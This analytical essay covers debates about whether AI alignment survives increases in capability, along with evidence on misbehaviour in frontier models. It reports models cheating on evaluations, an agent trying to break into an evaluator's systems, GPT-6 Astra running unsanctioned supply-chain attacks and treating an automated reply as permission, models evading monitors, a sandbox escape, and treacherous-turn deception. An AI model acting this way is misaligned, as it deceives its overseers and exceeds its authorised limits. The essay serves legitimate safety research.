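Most of the dispute is about the second step, because developers wouldn't need a rehearsal if strong systems behaved like weak ones. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argues that strong systems will behave differently, because capability generalises further than alignment. He expects an eventual "sharp left turn", in which some AI becomes able to master fields it never trained on, such as bioengineering, but the good behaviour its developers trained into it doesn't extend that far.

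Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in video games. The AI learns to pursue goals described in English, to let certain characters remove it from the game, and to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft. It also gives the right answers to moral dilemmas. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes generally capable. Its skills carry over to the real world, but its willingness to be shut down doesn't.

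His explanation is that experience corrects a system's mistaken beliefs but not its mistaken goals. If a system misjudges how much weight a bridge can carry, its predictions will fail whatever its goal. Many kinds of training therefore push systems towards the same accurate ways of thinking. No similar pressure pushes a system towards its developers' goals, because it can reason well in pursuit of almost any goal.

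Better reasoning may undo a system's training to accept shutdown, because the system can achieve few goals once someone has switched it off. Yudkowsky compares this training with teaching a system arithmetic plus one exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. The system may follow the exception on practice problems, but he expects it to stop doing so on new ones.

The evidence for this is mainly one analogy, with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and this gave people appetites for food and sex. When people became clever enough to understand this, they didn't adopt reproduction as their goal, and they invented contraception. Soares treats this as the only real example of an outside process producing general intelligence. A single example is weak support for a confident prediction, particularly as natural selection had no means of detecting and correcting the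 problem.

Soares says that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might AI passing certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, though he can't specify those levels. He admits that sceptics will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, because he expects little new warning. The theory therefore makes few predictions that anyone could check in time, so it is hard to use for setting requirements.

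### A good record that fits both futures

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described how a long record of improving safety could mislead people. In his scenario, excerpted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians. Engineers respond by making the systems smarter, and accidents become rarer. People conclude from the accident statistics that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more general AI in a sandbox. It behaves better as its intelligence increases, so they release it, with disastrous results.

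Bostrom writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous", and he calls the change a treacherous turn. In the best-known version, the AI deceives people by cooperating while it is weak so that they will give it the power to stop cooperating.

In another version, the AI deceives no one at first. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. It delights the sponsor by giving good answers and earning money, until it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier. The early reports of good behaviour were all accurate, and an inspector looking for a hidden plan would have found nothing. *Treacherous Turn*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the treacherous turn from the sharp left turn. In its simple example, the sharp left turn happens when the AI becomes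 general and its alignment stops carrying over, and the treacherous turn happens later, when the AI is strong enough to take over.

An unsafe AI might behave as well in tests as a safe one, because it is weak or because it knows that people are watching. The philosopher John Danaher objected on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), that if Bostrom's view is right, no amount of evidence could rule out a treacherous turn, and a dangerous AI might already exist and be hiding its abilities. He saw this as a serious problem for the view, though not as proof that it was wrong.

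A short calculation shows when his objection applies. Let u be the chance, before any testing, that an AI will be unsafe once it is strong. Let d be the chance that testing would expose an unsafe AI, and assume that a safe one always passes. Then

chance that an AI with a clean record is unsafe = u(1 − d) ÷ [u(1 − d) + (1 − u)].

If u is 10%, the results are as follows.

| Chance that testing exposes an unsafe AI | Chance that an AI with a clean record is unsafe |
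|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

A clean record is evidence of safety in every row except the first, where unsafe systems always pass. The more likely the tests were to catch an unsafe system, the stronger that evidence is.

Running more tests reduces the risk only up to a point. If each test independently has a 5% chance of exposing an unsafe AI, a hundred tests would expose 99.4% of unsafe AIs. But suppose that one unsafe AI in five would pass every test, either because it recognises the tests or because it has no reason to misbehave until it is stronger. The chance that an AI with a clean record is unsafe then stays above 2%, even after a million tests. To reduce it further, testers need a different kind of evidence, such as an examination of the system's internal workings.

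### Which steps the critics reject

Few critics deny that losing a fight with a superintelligence would be final. The best-known reply comes from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop training on human feedback. Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can't learn much about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. It says Yudkowsky often blurs the two claims. The reply therefore disputes the move to the fourth step.

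Deception is Christiano's best example. Yudkowsky had guessed that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear after AI systems had begun to deceive their developers, when developers could no longer trust what they observed. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance. He argues that they lose anyway if they fail to solve it, and that solving it would let them study the remaining problems.

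Christiano also rejects the second step as Yudkowsky states it, because developers keep training as the system improves and can correct each model at roughly its own level, rather than aligning a weak system and hoping that the result holds in a much stronger one. He doubts that an AI could conceal its abilities for long, because training favours systems that do impressive things over systems that hold back. That is a good reason to expect warning of what an AI can do, but a weaker reason to expect warning of what it would do with more power, since an AI could show all its skill and still hide its intentions.

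He thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because developers choose what to reward. He expects that breeding humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would have produced both, at least within the present range of human behaviour. If the friendliest and cleverest people were always in charge of the breeding, he thinks it might keep working until far beyond current human ability, though he still expects it to break down eventually.

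Christiano also hopes that AI will speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Yudkowsky replies that people couldn't check the work of a system that outthinks them. Christiano thinks they often could, because checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field. Experiments in which weak supervisors oversee stronger models are relevant to this question.

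None of this leads Christiano to favor waiting. He thinks there is a good chance that AI will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He also thinks companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. In his view, this makes the problem much harder for institutions but doesn't make the science much harder.

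Reviewers of the 2025 book also disputed its sharp divide between before and after. Clara Collier argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that the claim of having only one try depends on AI's intelligence rising extremely rapidly, which the book hardly argues for. The philosopher William MacAskill thought that sudden, large leaps now looked unlikely, though he allowed that AI might go from automating AI research to superintelligence within months or years. Both deny that the stronger system will differ as much from the last one people tested as the book claims.

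Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, which is partly a critique of the book, starts instead from the goal of people controlling both an AI's motivations and its options well enough to use its labour safely. Controlling the options assumes that a stronger system gets new options and that people can deny it some of them by limiting its authority, which works only while the limits hold.

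### How much gradual progress helps

The disagreement over speed matters because gradual progress may give developers time to repair safety methods that break. Suppose that going from today's systems to dangerous ones in a single jump would give safety methods a 50% chance of breaking. Now divide the jump into ten steps with equal chances of a break, keeping the overall chance at 50%. Each step then has a 6.7% chance, because 0.933 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.5. If developers notice and repair every break in the first nine steps, only a break in the last can cause disaster, so the risk falls from 50% to 6.7%.

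That depends on developers noticing the early breaks. If they miss half of them, and an unnoticed break remains until the end, the risk is about 31%. If they miss all of them, the risk is 50% again, and gradual progress has not reduced it. After the first critical try, a developer that continues past the dangerous level takes another 6.7% risk with every further step of the same size and can no longer count on being able to repair a failure.

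In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave their developers something like a rehearsal. People noticed, nobody died, and OpenAI tightened its controls. But in September an agent escaped from a training sandbox, as Constantin recounts in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). These incidents support the gradualists' claim that failures will be noticed, much as Narayanan and Kapoor argued. They give less support to the claim that developers can fix them, and Yudkowsky had warned that problems might return after a first patch. A failed sandbox is also a simpler problem than a system that has learned to hide its goals.

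People who expect gradual progress can cite the years without a sharp left turn. A commenter on *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, argued that developers learn from each generation of models and can add whatever they find missing to the training data or to the written description of how a model should behave. The commenter made an exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with less and less human involvement, and wanted it banned. Someone replied, admitting the reading was uharitable, that this amounted to saying that because there hasn't been a sharp left turn yet, there never will be. Another commenter, on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, suggested that improvement could be gradual and predictable until AI can do research by itself, and then jump.

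The review also presents the view, opposite to Soares's, that alignment generalises farther than capability. It attributes part of the disagreement to how much autonomy or supervision each writer expects future AI to have, and its own conclusion is mostly pessimistic. Soares pictures a system reasoning for itself in situations no person has seen, whereas optimists tend to picture one that people keep correcting. So the speed of progress matters less than it first appears, because slow progress under poor supervision would still leave developers without the corrections that rehearsals are supposed to provide.

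### The case for stopping

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Their book calls for an international agreement to halt the work, and suggests that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. This rule would restrict people who have built nothing dangerous, but on their argument it has to, because it would be too late to act once a dangerous system existed.

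The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, along with strong public support. Its signatories include Russell and the neural network pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Russell described it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

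People can support the *Statement* without accepting the whole first-try argument, since it doesn't restrict weaker systems or research on them. A gradualist might hope to reach the consensus through many successful rehearsals with weaker systems. If Yudkowsky is right, rehearsals could never justify that consensus, and scientists would need a theory good enough to predict how a system will behave before anyone builds it. Requiring consensus could therefore mean a pause of a few years or of many decades.

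The obvious difficulty with halting AI development is enforcement. In 2022 Yudkowsky himself wrote that restraint by the leading developers would only buy time unless progress in both chips and software stopped completely worldwide. Christiano noted that governments have often failed to coordinate even when the danger was undisputed and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. Amodei wants to slow frontier development but rejects a full stop.

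### Limiting capability itself

In OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Brockman proposed shared standards and also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits fall somewhere between stopping and adding safeguards, and they could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

Yudkowsky fears that alignment will fail, while OpenAI's worry about systems beyond human understanding applies even if alignment succeeds. Suppose a perfectly aligned system runs a country's electricity grid by methods that no engineer can follow. The power stays on, and the engineers can still shut the system off. But they can't tell a good plan from a bad one, so they have no sound basis for deciding when to do so. In the earlier formula for harmful acts that slip through, the share that a reviewer catches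 (c) would be close to zero. Alignment would keep the number of harmful acts low without giving people control.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the possibility of a different kind of limit, a cap on how fast frontier capability could grow each year, with an international agency to inspect the most powerful projects. A cap on speed gives people more time between steps, which the gradualist argument requires, but it lets capability keep rising indefinitely. The new proposal would stop the rise until developers met the conditions for going further.

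To measure the rise, OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If a model gives two words probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing between eight equally likely words each time. A perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI calls this measure its closest approximation of a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and has decided to publish its own progress despite the commercial sensitivity. The idea came from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called on 22 November for shared measures of progress and agreement on the monitoring improvements needed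 at each threshold (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Its advantage is that models can't easily reach the top of the scale, which they have already done on many benchmarks. To compare scores, companies would still need to use the same text and keep it out of their training data. But perplexity doesn't measure a model's goals, how much authority people have given it, or how far it has gone beyond human understanding, which OpenAI wants to limit.

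The essay gives no numerical limit, and Constantin points out that it also doesn't specify what would happen if a company broke the rules. Altman called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. Others question whether the companies mean what they say about restraint. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, published a few weeks before the essay, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models despite public calls to slow down. OpenAI responds that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, even though this hurt its competitive position.

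A limit would answer the first-try argument only if it were set below the level at which a system could defeat its overseers, and nobody knows where that level is. OpenAI's monitorability threshold would help if monitoring got worse gradually, because developers could see the trend and stop. If Soares is right, a model could comfortably meet the threshold and its successor could still be beyond anyone's control.

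## Whether misbehaviour grows or shrinks as models improve

Soares predicts that good behaviour will stop carrying over to more capable models at some level of capability, while Christiano expects developers to keep correcting misbehaviour as models improve. Nobody can test either prediction on future models yet, but researchers have measured how misbehaviour changed from one model to the next. Some kinds have become much rarer and others more common, sometimes in the same model.

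### Pushing a flawed measure too hard

The best-known reason to expect stronger systems to misbehave more is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers can't have a person score every answer a model gives during training, so they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its scores instead. The reward model is sometimes wrong, and the harder a system searches for high scores, the more overrated answers it will find. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted.

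Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true quality of a model's answers changes as the search gets harder. Asking people would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for them, and its scores counted as the truth. Smaller reward models learned to imitate it. A language model then wrote n answers to each prompt, a small reward model picked its favourite, and the researchers looked up that answer's true score. For this procedure, called best-of-n selection, they found that

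true reward = d × (a − b × d).

Here d measures how far selection has moved the output from what the model would otherwise write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant a is the initial benefit of selection, and b is the rate at which the reward model's errors reduce that benefit. With n answers to choose from, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n, so even a small increase in d requires many more answers.

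If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the true reward rises to a peak of 2.5 at d = 5, then falls until the whole gain is gone at d = 10. A less accurate reward model might have a b of 0.25, in which case the true reward would peak earlier, at d = 2.

| d | Answers to choose from | True reward if b = 0.1 | True reward if b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
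| 4 | about 24 million | 2.4 | 0 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| 10 | about 7 × 10^43 | 0 | −15 |

Within each column, the flaw in the reward model stays the same from top to bottom, but it does little harm under light selection and ruins the result under heavy selection. The small reward model's own score keeps rising after the true score has started to fall, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it still did well when they tested it with up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to old data. When they used reinforcement learning instead of selection, the true score also rose and then fell, though along a slightly different curve.

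Gao and colleagues did not find that a more capable model exploits a flawed reward model more, although they had expected to. They compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters under the same reward model. The larger one gained less from selection, but its true score peaked at almost the same d, and the gap between its measured and true scores was almost the same. With only two sizes, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the damage depends more on how hard developers optimise than on how capable the model is.

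Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, got a different result in simulated control tasks, where more capable agents often earned a higher measured reward but a lower true one. In one task, software drove a car that had to merge onto a busy motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small neural networks let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it before it joined and left it stuck there, which raised the average speed because merging slowed down the many cars already on the motorway. The behaviour changed suddenly, so a developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little reason to expect it. The two experiments may differ because stopping the car exploits a single loophole that a small network doesn't find, while a reward model's errors are scattered among answers that any language model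 might write.

Both results are now history, since the language models came from the GPT-3 series and the driving software was far simpler than today's agents. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the language experiment with newer models, including a 70-billion-parameter one in the role of the people. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly in line with

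√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from and K is the amount of movement the developer allows, or d² in the earlier notation. Optimising harder therefore helps only if the reward model has learned from enough feedback. In best-of-n selection, K is close to the logarithm of n, so the number of answers to choose from can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The returns are poor, though. Doubling the gain requires four times the logarithm, which turns 1,000 comparisons into a trillion. A developer that keeps increasing its optimisation will run out of human feedback long before that.

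### How often models cheat on tests

Reward hacking also turns up when evaluators test finished models. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. It caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy to get a better score. The estimated task length depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

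| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. But whether Sol met a capability threshold of 100 hours would have depended on a scoring rule, so this kind of misbehaviour makes it harder to know how capable a model is. According to Bengio and colleagues, models had already begun to exploit loopholes in evaluations and distinguish tests from real use more often by early 2026.

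One model's record can't show a trend, and METR notes that the wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared several models on the same kind of task: finding a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system, within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes broke the rules without being prompted to. The Decoder lists the rates.

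| Model | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI found no clear tendency for cheating to rise or fall with capability. The GPT-5.4 figure comes from 475 runs. If the other models had about as many, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, though probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview cheated least, even though its hacking skills had led Anthropic to restrict it. AISI infers that how developers train a model strongly affects how much it cheats, which is encouraging because they can change their training.

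These rates are minimums, since AISI used another AI model to look for cheating and it may have missed some. When asked directly, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they said it was wrong less than half the time.

AISI also points out that cheating could have worse consequences even if it doesn't become more frequent, because a more capable model may cheat in ways that are more damaging or harder to detect. In one case, a set-up error made a task impossible, and the model was so persistent that it used an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

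### Two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI and OpenAI reached very different conclusions about the same model, GPT-6 Astra. AISI had tested Astra before its release in simulated security work, with set limits on which systems the model was allowed to attack. It counted the runs in which a model completed a supply-chain attack outside those limits by tampering with software that other people rely on. Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

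No real system was in danger. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the figures are for the model without one of its main safeguards. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state more plainly what was allowed, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. After reading the transcripts, though, AISI thought it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

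Astra was more careful than its predecessors in one respect, because it often asked for permission before attacking, which they never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% may also combine a greater readiness to attack with greater skill, since the figures count only completed attacks. The results would have been the same if Sol and Astra had both tried in 30% of runs, with Sol succeeding in about a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all of them. AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often, so greater skill probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But the figures don't show how much of it came from a greater readiness to attack.

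OpenAI reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes a simulation based on internal programming tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by a security company, gives the numbers as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Astra looked for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

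Simpler failures fell further. A prompt injection is an instruction that someone hides in a web page or document, hoping an AI agent will obey it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%, so it failed about 18 times less often. It also handled harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones, so it hadn't become safer just by refusing more.

Both conclusions can be right, because a model can misbehave less often in ordinary work and still be dangerous in other situations. OpenAI simulated ordinary programming work, in which a model rarely has a reason to attack anyone. AISI drew on earlier incidents to look for a failure it already suspected. OpenAI's figure is more useful for estimating how many problems a typical customer will have, while AISI's is more relevant to deciding whether to let the model do security work without its filters.

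### Fewer visible faults

The number of serious flags could also fall because the monitor misses more misbehaviour. Suppose the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, so that 73 flags represented about 91 cases. If Astra had misbehaved just as often but received only 34 flags, the monitor would have caught only 37% of its cases. OpenAI hasn't reported such a steep drop in detection, but it found that Astra was harder to monitor. Astra has more control over what it writes in its visible reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI's testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

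When METR tested Sol, it warned that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It found Sol's faults reassuring in one way, because the model cheated and concealed things so obviously that OpenAI would probably also have noticed something worse. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

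By this reasoning, both many faults and few faults are bad news, so no result could reassure anyone. METR addresses this by looking at how the developer achieved the reduction, which requires access to the company's internal systems. A drop in cheating has a good explanation if the developer removed training tasks that reward it, but is much less reassuring if the developer penalised the model for writing suspicious thoughts. OpenAI credits Astra's improvement to changes at several stages of training, from the choice of text to the grading. The improvement has not been steady, since OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was less honest about its own actions than its predecessor.

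Some of the improvement in the system card also comes from how the test prompts were chosen. Automated attackers wrote one set specifically to get past earlier GPT models, and OpenAI acknowledges that those models were therefore bound to score badly. Another set consists of cases that existing models weren't yet handling well. A new model would probably do better on both sets even if it were no safer overall, because it would be unlikely to fail on all the same prompts. OpenAI took half of the first set from an attacker it hadn't used in training, which guards against scores inflated by training on similar prompts but doesn't make the comparison with older models fair.

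### Safety scores that follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general reason to be wary of rising safety scores. The title is the researchers' term for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They collected dozens of models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used a statistical method called principal component analysis to reduce each model's results to a single capability score. Then they checked how closely the models' results on safety benchmarks followed that score.

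Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. One example is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A model that knows more does better on it without being any more honest. The pattern differed on other benchmarks. On a test of hazardous knowledge, including knowledge about weapons, more capable models scored as less safe because they knew more.

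Improvements of this kind do reduce harm, because a user who asks a medical question benefits from a correct answer whatever the reason for it. But they are poor evidence that a developer's safety work is effective, or that a model would tell the truth if it could gain by lying. They could also mislead anyone trying to keep safety level with capability, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory proposes. If the safety axis were a second measure of capability, a developer could follow the 45-degree line without doing any safety work.

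One way to deal with this is to compare a model with others of similar capability. If such models usually score 90 on a safety test and a new one scores 95, only the extra five points suggest better safety work. AISI's cheating rates are useful partly because they don't follow capability, so a developer can't expect to improve them just by making its next model more capable. OpenAI's gain on prompt injection may reflect better safety work, because the company trained Astra against an automated attacker. But without results for equally capable models that lacked this training, outsiders can't tell how much the training contributed.

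### Wrong goals and random errors

How dangerous a failure is depends partly on whether it follows a pattern. A bookkeeper who sometimes pays too much and sometimes too little is a nuisance, but one whose mistakes always put money into his own account is a thief. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of mistake AI models make. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

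error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. A model's incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, and 1 for a model whose errors have no consistent tendency.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Chinese Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about risky behaviour. In every case, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was only partly because harder questions take longer. Among attempts at the same question, long ones were clearly more incoherent than short ones, though about equally accurate.

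The effect of size was less clear. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate the steps of a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the correct goal before they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems' failures on complex tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

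This is good evidence against assuming that capability automatically makes a system single-minded. But incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while both random and systematic errors become rarer. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, with 0.24 from bias and 0.16 from variance, and a larger model has an error of 0.10, with 0.03 from bias and 0.07 from variance. Incoherence rises from 40% to 70%, even though the larger model makes fewer errors of both kinds. Random errors are also easier to reduce. Averaging several answers to the same question cut the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged, though averaging can't correct an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, once an agent has taken it.

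Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their study also provides little evidence about flawed training goals. Bias can arise because a model fails to learn its training goal or because the developers chose the wrong goal. All the tasks had clear right answers, so hardly any of the bias came from a wrong goal. They worry that when the goal is wrong, this bias will come to dominate, because the other sources of error shrink as models improve. Gao's curve shows what happens when the goal is wrong, so the two sets of results are compatible. Both suggest that developers should put more effort into getting the training goal right.

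A model can also be unpredictable about whether it will do something harmful and still be methodical once it starts. Measured by squared error, with an attack counted as 1 and no attack as 0, Astra's behaviour in AISI's simulations is 71% incoherent and Sol's is 94%, because each model attacked in some runs and not in others. Yet completing one of those attacks took a long series of deliberate steps, including deceiving the simulated developers.

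### Frequency, severity and opportunity

Most of these measurements count how often a model misbehaves, but the harm also depends on how much work the model gets and how bad each failure is. In OpenAI's simulation, Sol received a serious flag about once in 740 tasks and Astra about once in 1,600. A firm that switched from Sol to Astra and assigned a little more than twice as much work would therefore see about as many serious flags as before.

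The damage that misbehaviour could do seems to have grown. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later AISI test in which models tried to take control of part of a well-secured simulated company network. Sol failed every time. Astra succeeded in every run it completed, taking a median of about 43 hours. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so the test doesn't show that Astra could break into any real company. But a misbehaving Astra could probably get past some obstacles that would have stopped Sol.

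The amount of harm also depends on opportunity, and a tester can measure a model's propensity to misbehave only by giving it a chance to. AISI put forbidden targets within reach and switched off the filters, so its 29.2% figure is not a forecast of how often Astra will attack somebody while working for a customer. Conversely, a model may have a clean record because it lacked the access or skill to do anything worse. GPT-5.5's score of zero could reflect good behaviour or an inability to complete the attack.

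METR focused on capability when it tested Sol because it thinks models' lack of capability is still the main barrier to a catastrophic loss of control. It expects alignment to matter more as models improve. A propensity that does little harm in a weak model can therefore become dangerous in a stronger one, even if the propensity itself is no worse. Giving a model more access has a similar effect, as AISI learned when agents in one of its routine tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

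Counting incidents is also a poor way to rule out rare disasters, as the fleet of agents showed. Even if none of OpenAI's 54,218 simulated tasks had ended in disaster, disasters could still happen as often as once in about 18,000 tasks. A firm running 1,000 tasks a day would complete that many in less than three weeks.

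## Whether safety methods carry over to stronger models

AISI and OpenAI could count Astra's misbehaviour because a person reading a transcript could recognise it. Recognising misbehaviour gets harder as models take on work that few people can judge. Safety training has the same weakness, because developers reward the behaviour that evaluators rate highly and penalise what they rate poorly. An evaluator who can't tell good work from bad will sometimes give the wrong rating, and training will then reinforce the wrong behaviour.

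The owner of the plumbing firm can check an invoice against the job sheet. But if her assistant suggests restructuring the firm to save tax, she may not know whether the plan is legal. Rewarding the plans she likes would then mainly train the assistant to be convincing.

To carry over, a safety method must keep working on a stronger model whose developers can't fully check its output. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sets a higher goal of finding methods that become more effective as models become more capable. Even a method that keeps its success rate may no longer be good enough if people give the stronger model much more work, as in the example of the fleet of agents.

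### Weak teachers and strong students

Nobody in 2023 had a system that outperformed people at most intellectual work, so researchers couldn't test directly whether people could supervise one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisors. They trained it on correct answers and had it label new examples. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do without those mistakes.

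The researchers hoped the larger model would do better than its teacher because it had already learned a great deal in its initial training. A model that can write complicated code probably has some idea whether the code does what the user asked. The teacher's labels might then only need to show it which question people wanted answered.

Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered:

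performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor).

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 72%, and the copy with the perfect teacher 80%. The student gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so it recovered 60% of the gap. A student that only matched its supervisor would score 0%, and one that matched the copy with the perfect teacher would score 100%.

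All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. The results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Effect of the improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as common sense and ethics | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Encouraging the student to trust its own answers raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
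| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the gap was small | Training a chain of models of intermediate size, each teaching the next, helped |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, hardly ever over 20% | The chain of intermediate models made no difference |

Students did better than their supervisors almost everywhere, and the largest students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. But when the gap between student and supervisor was wide and training went on too long, students started to learn the mistakes too. Their accuracy rose and then fell, much as the true scores did in Gao's experiment. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the performance gap on language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers, which nobody will have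 for work beyond human ability.

The preference task is the closest of the three to real safety training, because developers use predictions of human preferences to reward and penalise chatbots. Weak supervision worked worst on this task. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

With the same supervisor, larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less on chess. A developer who tested only language tasks would have expected supervision to get easier as models grew. Experiments on weak systems can therefore be useful, but only if they include the kind of work the developer intends to supervise and gaps of several sizes between supervisor and student.

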